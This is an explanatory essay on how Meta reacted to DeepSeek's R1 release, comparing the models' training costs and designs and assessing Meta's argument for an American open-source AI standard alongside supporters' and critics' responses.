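# Meta's response to DeepSeek R1 and its case for an American open-source AI standard

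## What Meta did when DeepSeek R1 appeared

DeepSeek R1 is an AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It came close to the best American models on tests of mathematics, science and programming, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had reportedly spent far less on it than American companies spent on their models. The release was of particular interest to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, because the company had been giving away its own Llama models for about two years and wanted the rest of the industry to build on them. Within a week The Information, a technology news site, reported that Meta had four teams studying DeepSeek.

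### Llama, DeepSeek and the meaning of "open"

Large language models such as Llama produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Their behaviour depends on their weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, sold access to its leading models but kept their weights private, while Meta published Llama's weights. Meta's engineers wrote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that they hoped the release would "spur a wave of innovation in the research community". According to Huang in *Meta’s Open-Source AI Prepares to Go to Market*, Meta also had the commercial aim of making Llama the industry standard.

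Meta calls Llama open source, but strictly it is open-weight. Others can download, run and adapt the weights, but they do not have what they would need to rebuild the model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for freedom of use and information about the training data. Llama 3.1, the version current in mid-2024, meets neither requirement. The European Open Source AI Index notes that users must accept Meta's own licence, that Meta's public code covers running the model but not training it, and that Meta does not disclose the training data. The licence requires an attribution notice, binds users to an acceptable use policy and adds commercial terms. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits almost any use. It also withheld its training data, so R1 is open-weight too, but with fewer restrictions than Llama.

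Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had started with two university classmates, owns and funds it. High-Flyer trades using machine learning and had already built large computing clusters for that work. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model. A few weeks later it released R1, a version of V3 that reasons at length before it answers.

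DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train R1. DeepSeek gave V3 problems with checkable answers, had it write 16 attempts at each, and scored every attempt automatically, by comparing the final answer with the right one or by running the code against test cases. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The first version, R1-Zero, was trained without human-written examples of reasoning, and its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added a few thousand example conversations and further rounds of training to produce R1.

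R1 scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, where OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 75.7%, and 65.9% on a programming test, where o1 scored 63.4%. DeepSeek reported results for both models on eleven benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six, according to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*. Companies tend to publish results from tests that favor their own models, so o1 was probably somewhat better overall. But o1 cost far more, at $60 per million output tokens, compared with about $2.20 for R1.

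### The four war rooms

Kalley Huang and Stephanie Palazzolo first reported in The Information on 26 January 2025 that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers in response to DeepSeek. *Meta is reportedly scrambling ‘war rooms’ of engineers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) summarised their report in Fortune the next day. Two of the teams were to find out how High-Flyer had lowered the cost of training and running DeepSeek's models, so that Meta could use the same methods for Llama, according to one anonymous Meta employee cited by The Information. A third was looking into the data DeepSeek had trained on, and the fourth was considering how Meta might restructure Llama based on DeepSeek's designs. Mathew Oldham, Meta's director of AI infrastructure, had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's newest model could outperform even the next Llama, which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg,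 had promised for early 2025. The Information's report drew on two employees with direct knowledge of Meta's efforts to catch up.

According to The Decoder, an earlier leak on Blind, a site where employees write anonymously about their workplaces, had described panic in Meta's AI department.

A Meta spokesperson told The Information, "We regularly evaluate all competitive models in our development process," adding that Meta had done so since it formed its generative AI group and was looking forward to releasing Llama 4. The statement, as Fortune printed it, neither confirms nor denies the war rooms and does not address Oldham's remark. It does not contradict the story either, since a company can evaluate rivals routinely and still set up special teams when one of them surprises it. The story is plausible and detailed, but the number of teams, the division of work among them and Oldham's worry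 all rest on unnamed employees who spoke to one publication. The accounts in Fortune and The Decoder draw on that same article.

Meta showed no public sign of scaling back its AI plans. On Friday 24 January, before the story appeared, Zuckerberg had announced that the company would spend up to $65 billion on AI that year. On 29 January he told investors that the world's open-source standard should be American.

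### Why V3 was so cheap to train

Much of what the two cost teams wanted to know had already been published. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in unusual detail how the model beneath R1 was trained. The main run and the short stages after it took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip). DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, took 30.84 million GPU-hours, according to the model card reproduced in Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*.

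The difference comes mostly from one design choice. Llama 3.1 is a "dense" model, meaning every weight takes part in processing every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, the experts, plus one more that handles every token. A routing step scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights on any given token. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) helpfully compares the experts to specialised smaller models, one for maths and one for coding, though V3 learns the routing during training and no engineer assigns the subjects.

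A common rule of thumb turns this into an estimate of computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight per token: two to pass the token through the model and four to work out how each weight should change. So:

- V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The second result agrees with the total Meta itself published.

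| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 405 billion | 0.6 |
| Weights active per token | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Estimated operations | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million | 11.1 |

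Llama needed about eleven times as much computation and chip time as V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from active weights, of which Llama has 405 billion and V3 has 37 billion, since the two models were trained on almost the same amount of text. If V3 had used all of its 671 billion weights on every token, training on the same text would have required about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, over 50% more than Llama.

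The chips in the two runs also worked at about the same pace, roughly 340 trillion operations per second each, calculated by dividing operations by hours of main training. This is a little surprising, because DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips handle faster than the 16-bit format Meta used (Lockwood, *Llama 3.1*). But DeepSeek's chips, Nvidia H800s, had slower links to one another than Meta's H100s, and a mixture of experts relies heavily on those links because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to travel to eight of them. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's run reached about 23% of the chips' theoretical speed, and was more puzzled by how much the training cost than by how little. It saw no evidence that DeepSeek had understated the cost.

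Mixture of experts explains V3's price but does not by itself explain its quality. V3 scored 59.1 on the graduate-level science test and 75.9 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while the 405-billion-weight Llama scored 51.1 and 73.3. The companies ran the tests separately, so small gaps mean little. The gap is larger for Meta's mid-sized dense model, which has 70 billion weights. It took 7 million GPU-hours to train, two and a half times as many as V3, but scored only 46.7 and 66.4. Epoch AI attributes the difference to other improvements in V3's architecture and suspects that better data also helped.

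DeepSeek has not published its training data, which may be why Meta reportedly assigned a separate team to it. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, in this case OpenAI's. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper in Nature that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but accepted that V3 had taken in AI-written text already on the web. Lewis Tunstall, a referee and an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, could not rule out copying, but he thought DeepSeek had probably not needed to copy because other laboratories had repeated its method with good results.

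The mixture-of-experts design was already public. Google used it for machine translation in 2020, the French company Mistral had released a model built on it by January 2024, and DeepSeek described its own variant that month. Meta knew the design well but had decided against it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* explains that Meta chose a dense model to "maximize training stability" and avoided more complex kinds of reinforcement learning because they "tend to be less stable and harder to scale". DeepSeek made the opposite choices, using a mixture of experts in V3 and more complex reinforcement learning in R1.

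Meta had reason to be cautious, because the router in a mixture-of-experts model can start sending most tokens to a few experts, which wastes the others. The usual fix is an extra penalty during training, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustable bonus to each expert's score, lowering it after any step that overloaded the expert and raising it after any step that underused it. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back the training.

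### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The figure is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries, overheads and what High-Flyer paid for its chips. Comparing it with Meta's $65 billion budget would be misleading, because that budget included a large data centre and new staff. The fair comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which would have cost about $62 million at the same rental rate, far more than DeepSeek's model.

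Training R1 added little to the cost of V3. DeepSeek gave no figure in January 2025, and Epoch AI estimated about $1 million from the details in the first version of the paper. The version published in Nature that September gave a lower figure of $294,000. DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to make R1-Zero and about 80 hours to make R1, and used another 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare example answers. The total was 147,000 GPU-hours, priced at the same $2 rate, and excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model. By DeepSeek's accounting, V3 and R1 together cost just under $5.9 million. The Scientific American article explains this correctly, but the line under its headline gives the cost of making R1 as $300,000, which excludes V3.

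V3 is cheap to run as well as to train because it uses 37 billion weights per token. It also saves memory by compressing the record it keeps of the text it has already read. But Epoch AI thought that most of the gap between DeepSeek's price of $2.20 and OpenAI's $60 arose because DeepSeek took almost no profit margin while OpenAI took a large one. If so, Meta's cost teams were partly trying to explain a pricing decision.

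### What Meta took from DeepSeek

Meta had learned from DeepSeek in a small way before R1 existed. In July 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cited DeepSeek's work as the precedent for Meta's method of picking out web pages containing code and mathematics.

DeepSeek in turn used Meta's models. Alongside R1 it released six smaller models, which it made by training existing open-weight models on 800,000 sample answers, most of them reasoning examples from an R1 checkpoint. Two of the six started from Llama and four from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Meta had itself encouraged distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, when it changed its licence with Llama 3.1 to let developers use Llama's outputs to improve other models. Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Llama 3.1* and said researchers had mostly ignored the old restriction anyway.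 Some Meta staff were upset that R1 had incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture, according to unnamed people cited in Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). DeepSeek's paper documents the two smaller models based on Llama, but it names only V3 as the base for the full R1.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as a mixture of experts, reversing the design choice it had defended nine months earlier. *Evolution of Meta's Llama Models and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) lists two versions, Scout with 16 experts and Maverick with 128. A third, Behemoth, was still in training and was rumoured to have about 2 trillion weights, 288 billion of them active.

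It is harder to tell whether Meta did so because of DeepSeek. Telecomlive's *How China’s DeepSeek may have made Mark Zuckerberg lose faith* summarises reports from CNBC and the Financial Times, whose sources said Llama 4 tried to copy DeepSeek's techniques. They may be right about some techniques, but the timing fits poorly for the basic design. R1 came out only about three months before Llama 4, V3's main training run alone lasted about 55 days, and papers on mixture of experts had been appearing throughout 2024. Meta probably settled on the design before the war rooms met, perhaps with DeepSeek's earlier models in mind. Late borrowing was more feasible in the later stages of training, since R1's reinforcement learning took under twelve days of machine time, but we can only guess whether Meta used the war rooms' findings there.

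Despite its broad design, Llama 4 was not received as well as R1. It "failed to captivate developers", according to Newsio, and Telecomlive links its poor reception to Zuckerberg's decision to overhaul Meta's AI work. Oldham's reported fear that the next Llama would already be behind when it arrived had been about right. The overhaul eventually produced Muse Spark, a model outside the Llama line that Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) calls Meta's most credible yet.

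## Meta's argument that the open standard should be American

While its engineers studied DeepSeek's methods, Meta argued to investors and politicians that developers around the world would settle on one family of open models as their standard, and that the United States should make sure that family was American. Zuckerberg told investors this on 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, but Meta had already made the same argument to the US government in March 2024.

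### The argument before R1

In early 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for comments on the risks and benefits of publishing the weights of powerful models. Meta (2024) replied that restrictions would leave "a vacuum that other countries would be eager to fill". Meta wrote that if developers everywhere built on American technology, the United States could "embed our innovation and values in the fabric of the AI revolution" and would have more influence in international talks about governing AI.

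Meta cited two precedents. The first was that the United States restricted exports of some kinds of encryption in early web browsers, then later rolled back many of those restrictions. The second, which is closer to the case of AI models, was 5G mobile networks. Unclear American rules on dealing with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei discouraged US firms from helping to set the 5G standards, and Meta believes this helped Huawei dominate the market. If Meta is right about 5G, a government that tries to contain a rival can weaken its own companies' influence over a standard.

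Meta had weaker evidence that foreign models were catching up. In a footnote, it listed models from Tencent, Baidu, Alibaba and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates, relying mostly on their developers' claims. Of the three Chinese companies' models, Meta described only Alibaba's as open source.

Zuckerberg was more defensive about China in the open letter he published with Llama 3.1 that July. *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a blog note by Hasnain with the same title as the letter, quotes the passage. Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not get them. Zuckerberg answered that this would not work, because America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies could do little to stop a theft. He argued that closing the models would therefore hurt American startups and universities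 without keeping the technology from China. The same week, he called the idea of locking China out of AI "really wrong", according to a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, published in The Express Tribune as *Zuckerberg opposes locking China down on AI technology* (2024).

The argument from theft is reasonable but limited. A thief has to succeed with each new model, and only the thief benefits, whereas anyone can download a published model the day it comes out. So closing a model would probably still slow China down somewhat. Zuckerberg also called open, decentralised innovation America's advantage, but in this passage he was mainly answering an objection.

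By November, Meta was presenting China as a reason for openness. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was offering Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. He wrote that China and other competitors were racing to develop their own open models. He thought a global open-source standard was "likely to emerge", as had happened with Linux and Android, and would become embedded in manufacturing, finance and online commerce. In the next sentence he dropped the "likely" and wrote that this would happen "whether the United States engages or not". If so, the United States could not prevent an open standard by holding back its own models, and could only influence whose standard it was.

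Zuckerberg praised DeepSeek's technology on Joe Rogan's podcast in early January 2025, before R1 came out, but expressed some hesitation about its connections to China, according to The Japan Times (2025). He complained on the podcast that DeepSeek's model would not give an opinion of Xi Jinping and that it denied the Tiananmen Square killings.

### DeepSeek on the earnings call

Meta held its call with investors nine days after Donald Trump took office. In his opening remarks, Zuckerberg welcomed "a US administration that is proud of our leading companies" and that would defend American values and interests abroad. Meta's argument about national advantage suited the new administration, but it was not just an attempt to please Trump, because Meta had made the same argument to the Biden administration.

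In the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg raised the idea of an American standard when Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked how open source affected Meta's competitive position and whether it could reduce the cost of AI. Zuckerberg compared Llama with Open Compute, the project through which Meta shares the designs of its data-centre equipment. Meta had not been the first to build such systems, so it gained little by keeping its designs secret. Once it shared them, other companies adopted and improved them, suppliers standardised on them, and prices fell for everyone, including Meta. Zuckerberg expected the same of Llama. The more people used it, the more chip makers and developer platforms would optimise their products for it, and the cheaper it would be to run.

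This commercial argument would work just as well if China had no AI industry. Zuckerberg then brought up DeepSeek, which Sheridan had not mentioned. He said that "there's going to be an open source standard globally" and that it should be American for the sake of national advantage. He added that the recent news had "only strengthened our conviction" that Meta was focusing on the right thing. Fortune (2025) paraphrased him as saying that DeepSeek's openness proved Meta had been right to open Llama, which is a stronger claim than the one he makes in the transcript.

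Douglas Anmuth of JPMorgan then asked what it would mean for Meta if DeepSeek and others used Llama to train models faster and more cheaply. Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek had done several new things that Meta was "still digesting" and hoped to adopt. Although he wanted the open standard to be American, he treated learning from competitors as normal for the industry, "whether it's a Chinese competitor or not".

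Anmuth had also asked about spending. If DeepSeek could train a good model for a few million dollars, investors might wonder why Meta needed to spend up to $65 billion in a year. Zuckerberg thought it was too early to say how DeepSeek would affect that budget, but gave two reasons to keep building. Reasoning models give better answers with more computation, so savings in training might go towards answering questions. Meta also had billions of users to serve, which is expensive even if training is cheap. He said he would bet that heavy investment would be an advantage, but admitted that Meta might "learn otherwise at some point".

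### The premises and the evidence for them

Meta never set out the argument step by step, but its documents from 2024 and early 2025 fit together like this:

1. Open models will spread so widely that one family becomes a global standard, as Linux did for servers.
2. Chip makers, cloud companies and developers will adapt their products to the most widely used family, which will make it cheaper and better and help it stay ahead.
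3. The country that produces the standard will benefit, because the models will carry its values, improve its security and help its economy.
4. If American companies do not supply the standard, Chinese companies will.
5. Therefore, US policy should favour American open models, above all by leaving companies free to release them.

Meta supported the second premise best. Open Compute is a precedent, and so is PyTorch, which Meta released in 2016 for building AI models. Meta told the Commerce Department that more than 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch and had built over 150,000 projects on it. Meta could also point to Llama's popularity. *AI for all*, the company's paid message on the news site Axios, put Llama's downloads at more than 1 billion. But models are easier to replace than software like PyTorch. Leaving PyTorch means rewriting a lot of code, while a programmer can often swap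 one open model for another by changing a few settings. A popular model may therefore lose its lead much faster than PyTorch would.

The first premise is mostly an assertion. Clegg's examples show that an open standard can emerge, but Android shares the phone market with Apple's closed system. Clegg also did not explain why developers would settle on one family of models instead of using several. In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg mentioned DeepSeek and other Chinese models while explaining how open-source AI was taking off. These models are good evidence that open models were spreading, but they are also evidence against convergence because they gave developers more good families to choose from.

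The third premise contains the most claims and has the least evidence behind it. On values, Meta wrote that American models would learn from data reflecting American values and would not be subject to censorship, while foreign ones might fall under the laws of unfriendly governments. The answers about Xi and Tiananmen that Zuckerberg described to Rogan make this a serious concern, at least for people who use a Chinese model without modifying it. But developers can retrain an open-weight model, and Meta itself listed the freedom to adapt models among the main benefits of publishing weights. Being easy to change makes a model's country of origin matter less to what it will say. Meta's claim therefore depends on how often developers keep the original behaviour, and Meta offered no evidence of that.

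Clegg also wrote that the standard should rest on "high standards of openness, transparency and accountability", which he associated with American leadership. But DeepSeek released R1 under a more permissive licence than Llama's, and neither company disclosed its training data, so a developer who cared only about openness would have had reason to prefer the Chinese model.

Meta's economic evidence is too general to show that the open standard should be American. Under a heading about the benefits of open models, Meta cited an estimate that foundation models (large general-purpose models) could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the global economy. That figure covers open and closed models, both American and Chinese, so it does not measure what the United States would lose if its companies built on Qwen or DeepSeek instead of Llama. The security argument is more specific. Agencies can run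 an open model on their own computers, which makes it suitable for classified work, and Clegg reported that Oracle was already using Llama to help aircraft technicians find faults faster. A defence agency would understandably want an American model for this, but any good American open model would meet that need, even if the rest of the world used something else.

R1 strengthened the fourth premise more than the others. In March 2024 Meta had to rely on a footnote about what Chinese companies claimed for their models, but by January 2025 it could point to R1 as evidence.

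However, R1 also exposed a gap between the premises and the conclusion in Meta's argument. American companies were free to publish their weights throughout this period, so regulation had not held Meta back, yet DeepSeek still overtook Llama. Meta could reasonably reply that restrictions would have made things worse. I think that is right, but it only shows that the government should not interfere. To show that policy could win the contest for American companies, Meta needed to identify a policy that was slowing them down, and it made little attempt to do so until later.

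### What Meta asked for in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 the White House asked for suggestions for an AI Action Plan. In its submission, which it gave to the technology newsletter Platformer, Meta argued that export controls on open models would take the United States out of the race, "allowing Chinese companies like DeepSeek to set the AI standard" and to spread authoritarian values. Meta also asked Trump to declare by executive order that training on copyrighted material is fair use, which requires no permission from the copyright holder. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that Meta and OpenAI were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek was widely known, and that Meta did not mention the use of Llama in applications for the Chinese military.

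Meta's 2024 filing to the Commerce Department discussed safety at length, including the more than 350 people who had tested Llama 2 for dangerous behaviour. According to Platformer, the word "safety" did not appear in Meta's 2025 submission.

The Action Plan of July 2025 gave Meta much of what it wanted on openness by encouraging open models. Semafor described the plan as a "more the merrier" approach to advancing AI on American terms. But Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to* that by the end of that month Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". He cited the risks of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Meta had told the Commerce Department in 2024 that it would not necessarily open every model and might keep some closed because of risk or cost, so Zuckerberg's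 statement was less of a reversal than it seemed. Still, it weakened Meta's public case, because the company was asking the government to support American open models while becoming less definite about supplying them.

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in July 2026, when some politicians in Washington wanted to keep Chinese models out of the country. He told the Financial Times that a ban was "not an effective solution" (Constantin, *Mark Zuckerberg says the US should not block Chinese AI models*, 2026). He thought the United States should work out where it was behind and fix those problems. The same week, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that the defining question was who would have access to superintelligence (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026). A long essay followed on 10 August, the day Meta released a new open-weight model,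 as part of what Fortune (2026) called a "coordinated media blitz".

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* bases its argument on a balance of power. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. He argues that this person would win cases unfairly, but that if everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He concludes that the safest course is to distribute superintelligence widely. Among countries, however, he wants America and its allies to lead rather than share power equally, and he supports continued export controls on chips to slow foreign laboratories.

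His case for American open models also differs from the one he made in 2025. He no longer predicts a single global standard, and says only that open models will make up "a large percent of global AI use", which is a weaker but more believable claim. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models because they would leave Americans with worse AI and concentrate control of it. This is compatible with the company's earlier warning about authoritarian values spreading through Chinese models, because an American ban would not stop developers in India or Brazil from using DeepSeek, whereas a better American model might.

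Zuckerberg also names policies that he thinks are holding American companies back, including rules on training data, which Meta had already raised in its 2025 submission. He says foreign laboratories face fewer restrictions, but does not specify which rules he means or how much difference they make. DeepSeek keeps its training data secret, so outsiders cannot check whether looser rules helped it.

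Zuckerberg also defends distillation. He argues that everyone should be free to learn from "anything you can observe", and that the United States cannot lead in open source if it restricts itself here. Meta had already applied this principle to Llama's outputs in 2024. But ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) pointed out that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek of doing so. Zuckerberg's principle would protect DeepSeek as much as Meta. It would also be especially useful to companies that were behind the leaders, as Meta was by then.

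Zuckerberg writes that companies copy one another's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Publishing the weights of a leading model would give away some of that lead. In 2024 he argued that China would steal the models anyway. In 2026 he promises only that Meta will release "some" open models, which would let it keep its most valuable ones to itself.

Meta was already presenting its open-source strategy as a contest with China before R1 appeared. It had made the argument in writing to the Commerce Department ten months earlier, and Clegg had published it in November. R1 gave Meta a much better example, which it could name in its submissions. Zuckerberg came closer to recasting the strategy in 2026, when he stopped predicting a single standard and made the case for American open models part of a broader argument about the balance of power.

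## How supporters and critics received the argument

The people who commented most directly on Meta's argument in early 2025 wondered whether Meta could still supply the American standard it wanted. In January, Zuckerberg had told Joe Rogan that if everyone was going to use one open model, Americans should want it to be theirs. A Bloomberg report, reprinted by TechCentral as *DeepSeek a big test for Meta and its embrace of open-source AI* (2025), described R1 as a threat to that plan because developers now had a strong open model from China. Luke Sernau, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked at Meta, told Bloomberg that Meta had invested in open models partly for "a chance to own the ecosystem", and that DeepSeek "calls all of that into question".

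Sernau works for a competitor, but his point follows from Meta's own reasoning. If chip makers and developers adapt to the most popular open model family, a better free rival can take those benefits away from Meta. Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, was less worried. In the same TechCentral article, he called Meta "a pretty good copycat" and expected it to catch up within the year by using DeepSeek's techniques. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that a Meta team was already studying DeepSeek, as Meta had done with GPT-4 and Gemini. This supports Meta's statement that such work was routine. Khan was too optimistic about the timing, because Llama 4 disappointed developers that April.

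Lin writes in *DeepSeek's open-source AI breakthrough challenges Meta's strategy* that Sega Cheng, co-founder of the AI company iKala, expected R1 to make Meta reconsider giving its models away. Six months later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had to be careful about what it released, though he gave safety as the reason.

### The case for American open models

Supporters had made a fuller case before R1 came out. Meta had mostly asserted that open models would spread around the world. *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that they would spread because most countries can't afford to train a leading model, so for many of them an open model is the only way to take part. The full commentary, in Just Security, says China is investing in open source at every level from chips to operating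 systems, and its models are gaining users in poorer countries. It argues that restricting American open models would drive those users to Chinese ones.

This is a better argument than Meta's comparison with Linux because it does not require every country to choose the same model. R1's low price and permissive licence strengthened it. CNAS also asserts that the country supplying the models will gain "strategic security advantages" but does not explain what they are. A government that runs downloaded weights on its own computers depends on the supplier much less than it would depend on Huawei for a phone network, although it may still want the supplier's next version.

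Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology nonprofit, defended Meta by appealing to values. In an undated article for DC Journal, written after the 2024 election, he called Meta's openness "a distinctly American vision for AI's future" and an expression of the belief in free speech that Zuckerberg had set out in a 2019 lecture. To the charge that Zuckerberg had embraced openness to please the election's winners, Koopman replied that Meta had learned how to deploy new technology from its past troubles with online speech. This does not really answer the charge. Meta's March 2024 filing is better evidence against it, because it predates the election by months. Koopman does not mention DeepSeek, whose release makes it harder to see openness as distinctly American.

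The largest show of support came on 24 July 2026, when Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and many other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They never name China. They argue that open models let startups and hospitals use advanced AI cheaply, keep customers from being tied to one supplier, and help defenders find security flaws before attackers do. They also ask for specific policies, which Meta's submissions had mostly lacked, including more computing power for researchers and startups, and shared datasets and testing tools.

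The signers want a variety of competing models, so their argument does not depend on a single standard emerging. They are also more cautious than Zuckerberg about distillation. They defend it as a normal technique but accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a problem.

The signers could agree so widely partly because signing didn't commit them to publishing anything. OpenAI and Google generally keep their most advanced models closed, as Fortune noted the following month. Several signers, such as Mistral, Siemens and Sakana AI, are not American and presumably care more about access to open models than about American leadership.

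Opinion was divided even within OpenAI. According to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress. Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to remove their open-source competitors. Anthropic replied on 27 July that it had never wanted a ban.

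### LeCun's reading of R1

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw R1 as a success for open source rather than for China. On 24 January 2025, five days before Meta's earnings call, he addressed a post to people who believed China was overtaking the United States, telling them the correct reading was that "Open source models are surpassing proprietary ones" (reproduced in Kellogg 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He wrote that DeepSeek had added new ideas to open work such as Meta's PyTorch and Llama and published the results, so everyone could now use them.

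Zuckerberg agreed that R1 showed the strength of open models, but he concluded that the open standard had to be American for national advantage. If LeCun is right that everyone benefits from published work, Americans would benefit from a Chinese standard too. Meta's engineers were benefiting that week by studying V3. Zuckerberg's case therefore depends on some benefit that goes only to the country that publishes.

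A country could plausibly become dependent on a foreign open model, because the model's makers still decide what the next version will do, which languages it will handle best and whether to publish it. If it relied on DeepSeek, for example, it could keep using R1 forever, but would be left with an outdated model if DeepSeek stopped releasing new ones. CNAS has since noted that Beijing drafted export controls that may signal a retreat from open weights, so the risk is real. It is also a reason to want several suppliers, since an American company can stop publishing too.

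LeCun's claim was too strong as a description of the technology. OpenAI's o1 was probably still somewhat better than R1, and R1 was only one model. Seena Rejal of the startup NetMind was more accurate in telling CNBC, in an article republished by Newsio (2025), that open models could rival closed ones. By August 2026, Fortune described the American market as increasingly dominated by closed models.

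Zuckerberg made a similar mistake on the earnings call by treating Llama's success and the success of open models as the same thing. Constellation Research's *Meta on DeepSeek, custom silicon, AI optimizing engineering and business* reports that he thought Llama, and open source with it, might overtake closed models in quality and popularity during 2025. R1 had just shown that open models could advance without Llama in the lead.

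### Meta's interests and Llama's licence

Critics have long pointed out that what Meta recommends for the country is also good for Meta. In July 2024, Zuckerberg and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, each published an essay on how America should lead in AI. Altman wanted to keep the most advanced technology away from China and other authoritarian states, while Zuckerberg wanted to publish it. Pablo Chavez, a CNAS fellow who used to run public policy at Google Cloud, observed that each man's plan suited his company. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has to protect them. Meta mainly uses AI in its own products and does not want to depend on a supplier that could grow strong enough to threaten its advertising business.

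This analysis suggests where Meta's interests might differ from America's. A company that uses AI gains when AI becomes cheaper, whoever makes it. On 27 January 2025, when technology shares in the United States and Europe lost almost $1 trillion in value, Meta's rose by 1.9%. Bloomberg thought investors might be reacting to Zuckerberg's spending plans, but investors may also have seen that a cheap Chinese model threatened Meta less than it threatened companies that sold AI.

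Meta replies that the two interests coincide, and it has been fairly open about its own. Zuckerberg explained on the earnings call how wide use of Llama would lower Meta's costs, and Koopman calls the strategy "a calculated bet" rather than altruism. Meta's self-interest does not by itself make its argument wrong, but it is a stronger objection to the idea that everyone should build on one company's models. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future said in August 2026 that Zuckerberg was right that open-source AI is important, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Lane wanted as much competition as possible. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* was harsher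 about the same essay and described its imagined future as "primarily good for Meta".

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected to Meta's use of the word "open" as early as the release of Llama 2. OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* explains that an open-source licence may not discriminate against people, groups or fields of work. Meta's licence does both, since it forbids military use, among other uses, and requires any service with more than 700 million users to ask Meta for permission. OSI's separate definition for AI, published in October 2024, also requires disclosure about training data, according to The Verge's *Open-source AI must reveal its training data, per new OSI definition* (2024). But Llama fails even the older software definition, according to OSI's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, which accuses Meta of "open washing", or marketing something as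 open when it is not.

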